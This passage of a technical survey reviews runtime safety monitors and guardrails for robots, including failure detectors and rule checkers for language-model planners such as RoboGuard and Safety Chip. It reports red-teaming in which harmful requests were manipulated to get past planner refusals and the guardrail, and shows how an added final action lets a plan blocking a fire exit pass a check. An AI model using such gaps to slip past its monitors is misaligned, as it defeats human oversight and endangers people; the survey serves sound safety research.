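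A second set of 14 cases comes closer to that question. SPINE, a planner based on a language model, wrote the plans, and RoboGuard, which generates safety rules for such planners, supplied the rules and the monitor. Five cases produced no verdict because the two programs used different formats for the inspect action, and a monitor that crashes on an action gives no protection against it. Of the other nine plans, five were safe and four were unsafe. The ordinary check rejected two unsafe plans that named the forbidden region. The other two were false-safe: the check accepted them although the robot's route crossed the region and RoboGuard had written the correct rule every time. Four unsafe plans are too few to estimate how often the check fails.

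To test the search for safe routes, the researchers generated 30 maps of 25, 49 or 100 regions and put a hazard on the shortest route in each. They searched each map three times, each time with a different limit on how much longer than the shortest route a detour could be. GARV found a safe route in 72 of the 90 searches, and in the other 18 none existed within the limit. On the largest maps with the loosest limit, the median search took about two milliseconds.

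A much simpler method, deleting the forbidden region from the map and finding the shortest remaining route, gave the same answer in all 90 searches. An engineer therefore doesn't need GARV to find a detour if the rule is "never enter the construction area". Deletion can't express the stove rule, however, because the hall is forbidden only while the stove is on. Such rules are the reason to include the monitor's state in the search, but Das and colleagues tested them only in one designed case and in 80 comparisons on maps of 9 or 16 regions, where the search agreed with a full listing of the routes.

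All these tests ran offline on maps that did not change. No robot moved, there were no sensor errors, and every action stayed within its contract.

### When an action fails and the planner carries on

A contract can also list failures. Suppose the contract for stove_off includes the possibility that the robot's finger slips and leaves the burner lit. For the plan stove_on, stove_off, goto(porch), the search will then find a route to Bad, because the plan sends the robot to the porch even after a slip. GARV can't certify this plan unless the robot has to confirm that the flame is out before moving on. The contract only lists the possible outcomes, so the system needs another way to detect which one occurred.

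Robots often carry on without finding out. Zeng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *HELM*, ran OpenVLA, an openly available vision-language-action model, on 200 simulated tasks of five or six stages each. It failed 83 of them, and two annotators sorted the failures by what was missing from the robot's control loop:

| Category | What goes wrong | A kitchen counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Memory gap | The policy loses track of a stage it has already completed | The robot has lit the stove and no longer has any record of it |
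| Verification gap | The robot executes an impossible or mistaken action without a check | The robot turns the knob of the wrong burner |
| Recovery gap | After an action fails, the robot continues as though it had succeeded | stove_off slips, and the robot sets off for the porch |

Zeng and colleagues attribute 41% of the failures to the memory gap, 33% to the verification gap and 26% to the recovery gap. These shares add up to 100%, but they should add up to more, because 18% of failures reportedly belonged to more than one category. The figures are therefore best read as a sign that all three problems are common.

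In another of their experiments, telling OpenVLA which stages of a task were complete helped it more than a longer image history did. The model completed 58.4% of the tasks with its usual eight steps of history and 63.8% with 32 steps. When the researchers instead gave it a correct written statement of the completed stages, the rate rose to 72.4%. This fits the suspicion of Hu and colleagues that models can't extract much from a raw record of the past. But the statement came from the simulator, and a real robot would have to use its sensors to work out which stages were complete.

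### Reading failure from the policy's own predictions

The policy that moves the arm is one source of evidence. Many learned policies predict a sequence of motor actions, carry out the first few and then predict again. If a policy predicts 16 actions and executes eight, the last eight of one prediction cover the same moments as the first eight of the next. The two predictions should roughly agree when the task is going well, but when the policy is performing poorly, one may have the arm reach left and the next may have it reach right.

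Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, turns this idea into a detector called STAC. A single pair of predictions is not enough, because a policy may have two good ways round an obstacle and pick between them at random. STAC therefore draws many predictions each time and measures the distance $\hat D$ between the two distributions over the shared moments. It adds up these distances as the run proceeds:

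$$\eta_t=\sum_{i=0}^{j-1}\hat D\bigl(\bar\pi_{ik},\,\tilde\pi_{(i+1)k}\bigr), \qquad t = jk.$$

Here $k$ is the number of actions the robot executes before predicting again, $\bar\pi_{ik}$ is the earlier prediction for the shared moments, and $\tilde\pi_{(i+1)k}$ is the later one. STAC raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. To set the threshold, an engineer records the final totals of successful runs and picks a value that only a small fraction $\delta$ of them exceed. The probability of a false alarm on a new successful run of the same kind is at most $\delta$.

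This guarantee covers only false alarms. Agia states that the method does not guarantee detection of failures, which would require calibration on failed runs as well. The guarantee also depends on new runs resembling the calibration runs, and moving the robot to a different kitchen may break that condition without anybody noticing.

Unfamiliar surroundings do not always cause failure, though. In a simulated box-closing task with boxes of unusual sizes, the policy still succeeded 41% of the time. Three detectors that measured how far the robot's observations were from familiar ones raised an alarm in every successful run. The best version of STAC raised one in 7% of them.

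STAC often misses failures in which the policy is consistently wrong. If the policy keeps predicting that it will put the cup in the wrong place, successive predictions agree and the total stays low. In tests, STAC caught 44% of such failures. Agia added a vision-language model that judged from video whether the robot was making progress. Together they caught 93%, with a 7% rise in false alarms. The vision-language model took 14 seconds on average to answer, which is fast enough for a robot that has stalled but too slow for one about to drop a pan. On a real robot pushing a chair, STAC alone detected eight of ten failures, and the pair detected all ten. Both setups gave one false alarm in ten successful runs.

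### A progress probe and its false alarms

A policy's internal activations, the numbers its network computes between camera image and motor command, may also contain information about how far the task has progressed. In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) read this information from $\pi_{0.5}$, a widely used open vision-language-action model.

They ran successful demonstrations through the model and labelled each moment with the fraction of the run still to go, $\zeta_t = 1 - t/T$, where $T$ is the length of the run. They then fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations, to predict that fraction. The labels need no human work and no examples of failure. During a new run, the detector compares the probe's estimate $\hat\zeta$ with the value expected from the average length $\mu_T$ of a successful run:

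$$s_t=\hat\zeta(o_t)-\Bigl(1-\frac{t}{\mu_T}\Bigr).$$

Suppose stove_off usually takes ten seconds. After six seconds, 40% of the work should remain. If the probe estimates that 75% remains, the score is 0.35, and the detector raises an alarm when the threshold is below that. The detector never raises an alarm because a robot is ahead of schedule.

The formula has a built-in time limit. Once the run has lasted longer than average, the expected remainder drops below zero and the score keeps rising even if the probe's output stays the same. Bhardwaj and colleagues don't compare their detector with a plain timer, so it is hard to tell how many of the late detections depend on the activations.

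The main simulated test used 600 runs of six tasks, and half of the runs failed. The table gives the percentage of failures that each detector had caught by a given point in the run, at a threshold that caused false alarms in 5% of successful runs. The two SAFE detectors are classifiers trained on both successful and failed runs. Robometer is a four-billion-parameter vision-language model that estimates progress from video, and the researchers trained it further on the same successes and failures.

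| Share of the run elapsed | Progress probe | SAFE-MLP | SAFE-LSTM | Robometer, further trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| 50% | 19% | 8% | 37% | 34% |
| 75% | 54% | 41% | 59% | 62% |
| 100% | 64% | 77% | 72% | 72% |

The probe missed more than a third of the failures, and by the halfway point it had caught fewer than one in five. However, it needs no failed runs and takes 0.026 milliseconds per check, compared with about 550 for Robometer. This makes it easy to add as an extra source of warnings, but I would not rely on it alone to decide whether a robot can leave a stove.

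False alarms also add up over a long job. If each option has its own detector with a 5% false-alarm rate, and the errors are independent, a job of ten options that all succeed has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm ($1-0.95^{10}$). A sequence as long as Figure AI's 61-action dishwasher demonstration would average about three. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but the detector then misses more failures.

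Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the probe on 120 runs of a real robot arm, 20 for each of six tasks. They report the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen failed moment higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing would give 0.5. The probe reached 0.92 when the robot moved an open bag of candy and 0.87 when it stacked blocks, but only 0.26 when it poured coffee beans, which is worse than guessing. The researchers suggest that a few spilled beans change too little of the image to affect the activations. Yet the figure for the beans rose to 0.84 when they trained the probe only on other tasks. With 20 runs per task, the results for single tasks are unstable. The paper gives an average of 0.78, although the six task figures it lists average 0.72.

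### Learning from failed runs

A detector can also learn directly from failures. Recording that a run failed is easy, but marking the second at which it went wrong takes an expert's time. If a robot picks up a carrot properly and then drops it beside the bowl, labelling the whole run "failure" teaches the detector to associate a good grasp with failure.

Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, work around this problem with two training objectives. The first requires the highest score in a failed run to exceed the highest score in a successful run, which lets the detector find for itself the moment that indicates failure. The second requires the average score after the sharpest rise in a failed run to exceed the average before it. The resulting alarms came close to when human annotators judged that the failure had begun. Like STAC, the detector takes its threshold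 from successful runs, so its guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures.

Monitors that warn earlier can be less accurate. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to recognise failure in the current image and another to predict how the scene will look after the proposed motor actions, and raises an alarm if either detects too much risk. The paper compares this method with FIPER, an older detector that looks for unfamiliar images and uncertain actions. On ten simulated tasks with OpenVLA, FIPER had the better balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raised no alarm), at 0.81 against 0.77. But its first alarm came on average 81% of the way through a failed run, compared with 33% for ReAP, counting a missed failure as an alarm at the end. Later, more accurate alarms are better if the monitor only has to record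 whether stove_off worked, but they may come too late to stop the robot from knocking over a pan.

### Checking the scene itself

All these detectors give a general sign that something is wrong. The stove monitor has to determine whether the burner is off, and checking the scene directly is the more natural way to do that.

The monitor in *CARE* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) checks the geometry of the scene at key moments, such as when the gripper closes or lets go. It outlines the gripper, the object and the target in the camera image, estimates their depth and builds a rough 3D model of each. It then tests conditions such as whether the object is lined up with the gripper or close enough to its target. Each stage of the task has a condition that must hold before the robot advances. If it doesn't hold, the robot repeats the stage or makes a correction, up to a fixed number of attempts.

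The researchers compared this geometric monitor with one based on GPT-4.1, a general vision-language model, on three simulated and two real tasks. The geometric monitor averaged 93.8% accuracy and took 0.24 seconds per check, while the GPT-4.1 monitor averaged 71.4% and took 3.40 seconds. The accuracy gap was widest when one arm handed a block to the other, where the geometric monitor was right 96% of the time and GPT-4.1 half the time. GPT-4.1 is an old model by late-2026 standards, so a current one might be more accurate.

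The difference in speed matters if the robot sets off while the check of the stove is still running. In the earlier example, the robot reaches the kitchen doorway four seconds into its walk to the porch, so a 3.40-second check leaves 0.6 seconds to stop it before then, and a 0.24-second check leaves nearly four. Waiting at the stove for the result would be safer with either monitor.

Geometric checks require an engineer to define the conditions for each new kind of skill, and they cannot detect some facts. For example, a three-dimensional model can show that a knob points to "off", but not that a worn valve behind it has closed. The robot needs a flame or temperature sensor to check that.

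### Skills that predict their own effects

To check an outcome, the monitor needs an expected outcome to compare it with. Quartey trains skills, called Predicate-Action Skills (PACTS), that produce this expectation along with the movement. Given the current observation $o$, the skill generates a motor trajectory $x$ and a matching series $z$ of predicted facts, such as "the cube is in the box", from a joint distribution $p(x, z \mid o)$.

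PACTS generates the movement and its predicted result together, which keeps them consistent. If an object could be pushed either left or right, and separate models independently chose the movement and predicted the result, the robot might push left while the prediction described a push to the right. A contract lists everything that an action may do, whereas PACTS predicts what this particular attempt should do. A program can use the predictions to follow progress and replan when they change.

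A skill's predicted effects may not match what happens when it runs, and Quartey treats their agreement as something to test separately. People supply the list of facts that the skill can predict. If a skill predicts "stove off" and the monitor records this as an event, the trace contains a predicted effect rather than an observed one. It is safer to compare the prediction with a sensor reading and treat a mismatch as a failure.

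### A failed task and a dangerous one

The failure detectors above answer whether the robot is completing its task, which is a different matter from whether it is safe.

| | The robot is safe | The robot is in danger |
|---|---|---|
| The option succeeds | goto(porch) completes with the stove off | goto(porch) completes with the stove on |
| The option fails | fetch(parcel) fails because the front door is locked and the stove is off | stove_off fails and the burner stays lit |

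On evening B, even a perfect failure detector for goto(porch) would not raise an alarm, because the robot walks to the porch as smoothly as it did in training. In the locked-door case, the detector would correctly raise an alarm, although nobody is at risk. Connecting the alarm directly to an emergency stop would therefore stop the robot for harmless failures and miss the fire. The alarm should instead go into the trace as an event, so that the monitor can evaluate it together with the state of the stove.

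### Turning a detector's output into an event

A detector produces a stream of scores, which must be converted into the few definite events that the monitor automaton takes as input. The conversion should depend on which mistake would be worse. For the stove rule, the automaton should return to Off only when there is positive evidence that the flame is out.

| Evidence about stove_off | Event in the trace | Monitor's next state |
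|---|---|---|
| A check confirms that the flame is out | stove_off completes | Off |
| A check finds the flame still burning | stove_off fails | On |
| The check gives no clear answer | stove_off ends, result unknown | On |
| A timer ends the option and nothing checks the burner | stove_off ends, result unknown | On |
| A detector raises an alarm halfway through | Possible failure | On, until a final check |

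Only the case in the first row lets the robot leave the kitchen. The automaton needs no new transitions for the other rows. A possible failure shouldn't count as a definite one, because the robot may recover and finish the job, and an event can't be removed from the trace.

The planner also needs these events. If it has recorded the stove as off while the monitor is in the On state, it will request goto(porch), the monitor will reject the request, and the planner may make the same request again. If the planner's record includes "stove_off fails", it can plan a return to the knob instead.

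### A false report that the stove is off

The two possible perception errors have very different consequences. If the check reports a flame after it has gone out, the robot stays in the kitchen and tries stove_off again, which wastes a few seconds. If it reports that the flame is out while the burner is lit, the monitor moves to Off and allows the robot to walk to the porch. The monitor's verdict remains "inconclusive", as on evening A, and the rest of the trace may not reveal the mistake.

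Suppose stove_off fails on 5% of evenings, and the check is wrong 6% of the time whether the flame is lit or out, roughly the average error rate of CARE's monitor. The monitor then wrongly moves to Off on $0.05 \times 0.06 = 0.3\%$ of evenings, or about once a year if the robot cooks every day. Without any check, it would do so on 5% of evenings, or about 18 times a year. The check also causes an unnecessary second attempt on nearly 6% of evenings.

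This calculation assumes that a failed stove_off is no harder to check than a successful one. But the steam that makes the robot miss the knob may also hide the flame from the camera. A probe that reads the policy's activations is especially vulnerable because it relies on the same image and network as the policy that made the mistake. A temperature sensor at the burner would fail for different reasons, so it is more useful than a second camera-based detector.

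A monitor can also track several possible states at once. If the result of stove_off is unknown, the monitor records the set {Off, On} and updates both states at each event. It warns against an option if any state in the set could lead to Bad, so it warns against goto(porch) until a confirmed stove_off reduces the set to {Off}. This handles uncertainty that the sensors report, but not a wrong reading reported as certain, or a person relighting the burner when the robot doesn't see it. To catch the relighting, the trace must record the burner's state as well as the robot's actions.

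## Monitoring robots whose plans come from language models

The engineer who built the stove monitor knew that the home had one kitchen, one stove and a door to the hall. A planner based on a language model may work on unanticipated tasks in buildings its engineers have never seen. An engineer can't write "never enter construction_area_1" without knowing that the area exists. The broader rule "stay out of hazardous areas" applies anywhere, but an automaton can't check it because no event in the trace is named "hazardous area". Something has to work out which places and actions the rule covers in each building.

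### Fitting written rules to the scene

RoboGuard, the rule generator that appeared in the tests of GARV, uses a second language model, separate from the planner, for this job. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025), the engineer supplies a list of rules in ordinary English and a description of the robot's commands, such as goto and inspect, before deployment.

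While the robot works, its mapping software builds a semantic map, which is a graph of named places and things. Some nodes are regions where the robot can drive, and others are objects, such as people, chairs and hammers. The edges show which regions connect and from which region the robot can reach each object. The second model reads the rules and the current map, reasons through each rule step by step and writes LTL formulas for it. RoboGuard joins the results for all $n$ rules into one formula:

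$$\varphi_{\text{safe}} = \varphi^{(1)} \wedge \varphi^{(2)} \wedge \dots \wedge \varphi^{(n)}.$$

The atomic propositions are commands applied to places on the map, such as goto(construction_area_1). The second model never receives the user's request, so a user can't prompt it to ignore a rule.

The formula changes as the robot explores. In one run on a real robot, the map at first contained no people, and RoboGuard imposed no constraints. Once the robot found a person, RoboGuard added a formula that kept the robot from driving to where the person was. An engineer can also change the English rules to suit the job. For a simulated disaster-response robot, Ravichandran and colleagues dropped the rule about privacy and added "do not obstruct first responders".

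### A short plan, step by step

Suppose the engineer's rule is "do not leave a lit stove unattended", and the map shows a stove in the kitchen, a hall and a porch. The second model might write

$$G\bigl(\textit{stove\_on} \rightarrow ((\neg\textit{goto(hall)} \wedge \neg\textit{goto(porch)})\;W\;\textit{stove\_off})\bigr).$$

This is the earlier stove rule with "leave the kitchen" replaced by a list of the places outside the kitchen. If the robot discovers a cellar, the second model has to add the cellar to the list.

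The planner now proposes stove_on, goto(porch). RoboGuard's algorithm turns the plan into a sequence of symbols, one for each action. It converts $\varphi_{\text{safe}}$ into an automaton and feeds in the symbols in order, starting from the initial state. If the automaton ends in an accepting state, the sequence satisfies the formula.

| Symbol read | Unsafe plan | Symbol read | Safe plan |
|---|---|---|---|
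| (start) | Off | (start) | Off |
| stove_on | On | stove_on | On |
| goto(porch) | Bad | stove_off | Off |
| | | goto(porch) | Off |

Off is an accepting state and Bad is not, so the algorithm returns the safe plan unchanged and rejects the unsafe one.

Ravichandran and colleagues say RoboGuard replaces a rejected plan with one that obeys the safety formula and otherwise stays as close as possible to the original. However, their published algorithm returns only the formula, $\varphi_{\text{safe}}$. To turn that formula into a new plan, the paper relies on an earlier method for planning under conflicting rules. This step matters to the user because a robot can satisfy a formula that only forbids things by doing nothing.

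### What the theorem guarantees

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that RoboGuard always provides a plan that satisfies $\varphi_{\text{safe}}$, whatever the planner proposes. This guarantee is useful because the planner may be careless or manipulated by a malicious user. But it covers only compliance with the generated formula. Whether the formula captures the danger depends on the second model, as they acknowledge.

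One formula in RoboGuard's own instructions to the second model shows how the two can come apart. For rules against blocking a region $a$, the instructions suggest

$$G\bigl(\textit{goto}(a) \rightarrow F\,\neg\textit{goto}(a)\bigr).$$

Like the stove rule without a deadline, this formula has no bad prefix, but a plan has an end, so RoboGuard can reject one whose last action is goto(fire_exit). If the planner adds a final action that reports back to the user, the plan no longer ends with goto(fire_exit) and passes, even though the robot is still parked in front of the exit. This happens because the formula refers to commands rather than the robot's position, which is the source of the danger.

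Even a well-chosen formula can fail to account for the consequences of a command. In GARV's audit, for example, a robot's route crossed a region that RoboGuard had correctly forbidden.

### How RoboGuard performed

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard with SPINE, the planner from the GARV tests, and used GPT-4o for both the planner and the rule-writing model. They wrote ten versions of each of seven harmful requests, such as blocking an emergency exit or driving into a person. They ran each version in three kinds of simulated surroundings, for 210 runs per condition. As a worst case, they manipulated the instructions to get past the planner's own refusals.

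RoboGuard reduced the share of these runs in which the robot carried out the unsafe plan from 92.3% to 2.3%. When the manipulation targeted RoboGuard itself, the rate was between 2.5% and 5.2%. On a real wheeled robot given 35 harmful requests, the rate fell from 100% to zero, though with so few attempts the true failure rate could still be about 8%.

These figures show that RoboGuard is good at stopping deliberate misuse, but they are much weaker evidence about accidental mistakes, such as a planner neglecting the stove. Even without RoboGuard, the planner refused nearly all the harmful requests when the researchers made them openly, and carried out 1.3%. None of the seven requests involved harmless actions in a dangerous order. According to the paper, the remaining failures arose when the second model didn't write an adequate formula, typically because the rule concerned timing or order,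 or because the situation was subtle, as when a hammer could serve as a weapon. RoboGuard is therefore more likely to fail when safety depends on the order of actions.

In the office-building simulations, RoboGuard let through 4.3% of unsafe plans when the second model reasoned step by step and 12.8% when it didn't. Without the reasoning and with more randomness in the model's output, RoboGuard let through 25.7%.

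With RoboGuard, success on safe tasks stayed at 100% in simulation and on the real robot. But the ten safe tasks in each setting were mostly ones like counting chairs or inspecting a plant, which don't come close to breaking a safety rule. A fairer test of over-caution would include tasks near a hazard, such as fetching a pan from beside a lit burner.

Each check uses one query to the second model and about 4,330 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The paper lists three limitations. Larger maps and longer rule lists will make the query longer and the reasoning harder, a badly wrong map leads to wrong formulas, and LTL is poorly suited to some dangers, such as those that depend on how fast a machine can stop.

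### Other places to put the check

Four other systems check at a different point or get their rules from a different source. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) translates English rules into LTL, has an expert approve the formulas and then checks every action before the robot takes it. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) defines a small language for rules, each with an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response. *VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) uses a language model to review and correct a finished plan before the robot starts. *SafeInferCom* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) checks draft plans while the planner is still working towards an answer.

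| System | When it checks | What it takes into account | Who writes the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboGuard | When the planner proposes a plan | The actions in that plan and the current map | An engineer in English, then a language model in LTL |
| Safety Chip | Before each action | All actions since the task began | A person in English, then a language model in LTL, with an expert's approval |
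| AgentSpec | Before an action, after a change in the surroundings or at the end of a task | Usually the current state and the proposed action | An engineer, or a language model |
| VerifyLLM | Before the robot starts | A few neighbouring steps of the plan | A language model, from the task description |
| SafeInferCom | While the planner is reasoning | The whole draft plan | Whoever supplies the formal task description |

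The outcome in the dinner case depends on the third column. RoboGuard's algorithm starts the automaton from its initial state for each new plan, so the second plan, goto(porch), passes. RoboGuard would catch the danger only if the map recorded that the burner was lit and the second model wrote a stricter formula in response.

The Safety Chip's automaton updates with each action, so after stove_on it is in the state On and blocks goto(porch). This works across the two requests only if the same automaton is still running when the second one arrives. The monitor also checks the automaton when the planner declares a task finished. In one of the paper's examples, a rule requires the robot to visit a statue at some point after it has been in the hallway. When the planner tries to end the task before that visit, the monitor blocks it, and the planner adds the visit.

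An AgentSpec rule for the stove could have goto as its trigger, "the stove is on and the destination is outside the kitchen" as its condition and "stop" as its response. It would catch the dinner case as long as the robot's current state records whether the burner is on. The current state doesn't show whether the gripper has touched raw chicken. In AgentSpec's formal definition, a condition can use only the current state and the proposed action, but the conditions that a language model writes for AgentSpec are programs that receive the whole history. An engineer could use that history to check whether the gripper was washed after touching the chicken, but would have to write the code for that check, whereas an LTL formula can be translated automatically into an automaton that performs it.

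### How well people and models write the rules

The Safety Chip tests show most clearly what an approved formula adds. Yang and colleagues ran them in VirtualHome, a simulator of household tasks, with up to five rules per task. One set of tasks had only rules about the order in which the robot visits rooms, such as "Don't go to kitchen before bathroom". The other also had rules about objects, such as closing the fridge after opening it. The planner was a 2023 version of GPT-4. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the robot obeyed every rule and, after the slash, the percentage in which it completed the task.

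| Set-up | Room order | Rooms and objects |
|---|---|---|
| Planner without the rules | 38 / 90 | 30 / 94 |
| Rules included in the planner's instructions | 56 / 100 | 56 / 100 |
| Safety Chip, formulas not approved | 84 / 76 | 94 / 88 |
| Safety Chip, formulas approved by an expert | 100 / 98 | 100 / 98 |

Telling the planner the rules helped, but the planner still broke at least one in 44% of runs. A current model would probably do better. The 100% in the last row is nearly guaranteed because the monitor read the simulator's true state and blocked every action that the approved formulas ruled out. The third row, where no expert approved the formulas, is more informative. Mistranslated formulas let some violations through and stopped the robot from finishing tasks it could have done safely.

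Such an error can be as small as a single operator. The paper translates "Don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge" with $U$, but uses $W$ for a sentence of the same form about a bookshelf. As with the stove rule, $U$ adds an obligation that $W$ leaves out, which here is to put the fish in the fridge at some point. An expert can spot the difference, but most owners of household robots could not.

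Yang and colleagues also ran the system on a Spot, a four-legged robot, with up to ten rules per task. The robot obeyed all the rules in every run with the Safety Chip and in 34% of runs when the rules were only in the planner's instructions. Without the Safety Chip, it never obeyed all the rules when there were more than five. The researchers assumed correct formulas and no mechanical failures, so these runs tested whether the planner could handle many rules but not whether the robot could detect conditions such as a burner being off.

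Language models make mistakes more often in larger translations. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), reports a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. That language describes a whole planning problem, with its objects, actions and goals, so the figures don't apply to translating a single sentence about a stove, but they do suggest that someone should read the model's translations.

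AgentSpec's rules are easier for a programmer to read than LTL. Wang and colleagues wrote 12 of them by hand for a simulated household robot, to cover 250 hazardous tasks. One rule, which stops the robot from pouring liquid onto anything not on a list of suitable targets, handled 96 of these tasks. The rules cut the share of hazardous tasks the robot completed from as much as 79%, depending on the type of hazard, to zero in all ten categories. Its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.62% to 54.26%, and checking a condition took about a millisecond. The researchers based the rules on the benchmark's own descriptions of its risks, so the drop to zero is weak evidence about other kinds of hazard.

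They then had OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, write ten rules from 25 example hazards. On the remaining cases, the paper reports a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%, but it also describes 95.56% as the share of risky cases that the rules stopped, which would normally be the recall. It is therefore unclear whether the rules missed about 4% or about 29% of the risky cases.

When asked for a rule against dangerous pouring, o1 banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a plant. Its rule about lit candles failed to check whether the robot was picking one up. Its rule about what may go on a burner allowed a kettle full of wine. The household would notice the first mistake within a day, but probably wouldn't notice the other two until they caused a fire.

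### Checking a plan before the robot moves

VerifyLLM has a different purpose from the other systems, although it also uses LTL. Its formula comes from the task, not from a safety rule. For "heat water, add tea, serve", the paper gives

$$F(\textit{heat\_water}) \wedge F(\textit{add\_tea}) \wedge F(\textit{serve}).$$

This requires all three actions but does not specify their order, so a robot could satisfy it by serving an empty cup and heating the water afterwards. The language model has to detect such mistakes using its general knowledge. It slides a window of neighbouring steps along the plan and keeps, moves or removes each action, or inserts a missing one before it.

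Grigorev and colleagues compared the corrected plans with reference plans for VirtualHome tasks. Plans had an average of 16.48 order errors before the review and 9.47 after it. Without the LTL formula, the average after review was 9.80, so nearly all the improvement came from the language model. The measure compares the two plans position by position, so one missing step near the start can make every later step count as an error. It therefore measures similarity to a reference plan and can't show how many dangerous sequences the review removed.

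The window size limits what VerifyLLM can catch. A window of five steps gave the best results, and seven steps did worse than three. If the robot lights the stove at step 2 and leaves the kitchen at step 15, none of these windows can contain both actions.

SafeInferCom can connect distant steps because a conventional program checks the draft plan from its first action. It works with reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before they answer. When the model writes a word such as "wait" or "alternatively", which often marks a change of direction, SafeInferCom pauses it. A temporary branch of the same model writes down the plan implied so far, and the checker compares this draft with a formal description of the task. There are three possible results:

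- If the draft reaches the goal and breaks no constraint, SafeInferCom stops the model and uses the draft as the final plan.
- If the draft is safe but incomplete, the model continues.
- If the draft breaks a constraint, SafeInferCom tells the model which action failed and why. After the same violation at three checks in a row, it asks the model to rethink the whole plan.

Stopping early helps because these models sometimes find a good plan and then abandon it. On one set of puzzles, the largest model had already produced a valid draft in 84.4% of the cases where it failed.

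Across five sets of planning puzzles, SafeInferCom raised the success rate of a 14-billion-parameter model from 54.8% to 78.2%. Most of the "unsafe" drafts were harmless but contained an impossible action, such as moving a block with another on top of it. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved every puzzle. The VirtualHome result is more relevant to a household robot because no equivalent ready-made planner was available there. The same model's success rate rose from 20% to 59%, while its output grew from about 1,200 to 4,400 tokens per task.

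Speed may be a problem in a kitchen, since the largest model took an average of about 130 seconds per puzzle with or without SafeInferCom. The temporary branch can also produce drafts that misstate the reasoning. Its drafts agreed with human readings at 87.5% of the 128 points the researchers examined. Xu and colleagues limit their guarantee to the task description given to the checker. If the description has no rule about unattended stoves, a plan that leaves one burning counts as valid. SafeInferCom also plays no part once the robot starts to move.

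### Household tests of order

Benchmarks for household robots now include rules about order, but they differ in how much memory the rules require. *SafeMind* (2025) sorts constraints into three types. The first forbids a state, such as a blade spinning while a hand is inside. The second fixes an order, such as releasing the pressure in a pressure cooker before opening it. The third sets a time window, such as turning off the stove within two steps. Counting steps is convenient in a simulator, but it is an unreliable measure of time on a robot whose options vary in length.

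*SENTINEL* (2025) writes household rules in LTL. One requires that a dangerous appliance that is on must eventually be off. This is another rule without a deadline, so an evaluator can use it to grade a finished run, but a monitor can't use it during one.

In other tests, the order matters but the danger is visible in the current scene. *EMBGuard* (2026) uses IS-Bench, a set of 161 simulated household scenarios with 388 safety risks. In one scenario, the robot must take an electric blender out of a sink before wiping the sink. It can do this without remembering anything if it looks into the sink at the right moment. *SafetyALFRED* (2026) also defines hazards by the current state. Whenever that state meets one of six hazard conditions, the robot must correct the hazard before it continues. A planner could do well on such tests and still miss hazards that depend on earlier actions, such as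 touching salad with a gripper that handled raw chicken ten minutes earlier.

Two further benchmarks test whether models recognise danger separately from how they plan. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) has 438 cases in which a vision-language model must detect a robot's unsafe action in a household scene. *CAPSafe* (2026) tests language models on both single actions and long household plans, to see whether a model that recognises a dangerous action in isolation also keeps it out of a plan. To test memory as well, a benchmark would need pairs of runs that end with the same scene and the same proposed action but differ in what the robot did earlier. For example, the robot might have washed its gripper after handling chicken in one run, and only wiped it until it looked clean in the other.

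## Estimating the risk of the next action and of the steps after it

The checks described so far return "allow" or "block" for one plan or one requested option. An option can pass such a check and still leave the robot unable to avoid breaking a rule later. A yes-or-no check also treats a one-in-a-million failure the same as a near-certain one, so a contract that lists every conceivable failure may block almost everything the robot could do. To address both problems, a monitor has to look beyond the next option and estimate how likely each outcome is.

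### Computing the set of safe choices

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues built shields for programs that learn by trial and error and may therefore try any action. Their method combines two automata. One comes from the safety rule, like the stove monitor. The other is a coarse model of the robot's surroundings, which can leave out most details but must allow everything the real surroundings can do. Together, the automata define a game in which the controller and the surroundings take turns, and the controller wins if play never reaches an unsafe state.

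To keep the system safe, a shield must account for later steps as well as the next one. For example, a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge, so the shield must rule out any speed from which the car can no longer stop in time, even though nothing has gone wrong yet.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains how a program can solve the game by working backwards. The program first marks the unsafe states as dangerous. It then marks every state in which, whatever the robot does, the surroundings could respond in a way that leads to a dangerous state, and repeats this step until it finds no more. In each remaining state, the robot has at least one choice that keeps it out of the dangerous states, and the shield permits exactly those choices.

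The stove rule and the smoke-alarm rule illustrate this. Under the alarm rule, the robot's next event after an alarm must be leaving the kitchen. Suppose the alarm may sound at any moment.

| Round | State marked as dangerous | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Bad | The robot has broken a rule |
| 1 | Stove on, alarm sounding | Leaving breaks the stove rule, and anything else breaks the alarm rule |
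| 2 | Stove on, no alarm | The alarm may sound before the robot completes stove_off |
| 3 | None | With the stove off, the robot can leave whenever the alarm sounds |

The shield will therefore block stove_on, so the robot can never cook. The calculation is correct, and it reveals a conflict between the rules that two separate monitors would not detect until the alarm sounded. To allow cooking, the engineer has to relax one of the rules, for example by letting the robot leave a lit stove during an alarm.

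The time this takes grows in proportion to the size of the game. Könighofer and colleagues report that shields can handle models with billions of states, though real applications may need far more. Leaving out features that don't affect safety, such as what the robot is cooking, makes the model smaller.

### Filtering choices and correcting them

Alshiekh and colleagues place the shield either before or after the component that chooses the action. A preemptive shield gives the planner a list of safe options, while a post-posed shield replaces the planner's choice only if it is unsafe. On evening B, with the stove on, a preemptive shield would leave goto(porch) off the list. A post-posed shield would intervene only after the planner requested goto(porch), and might run stove_off instead.

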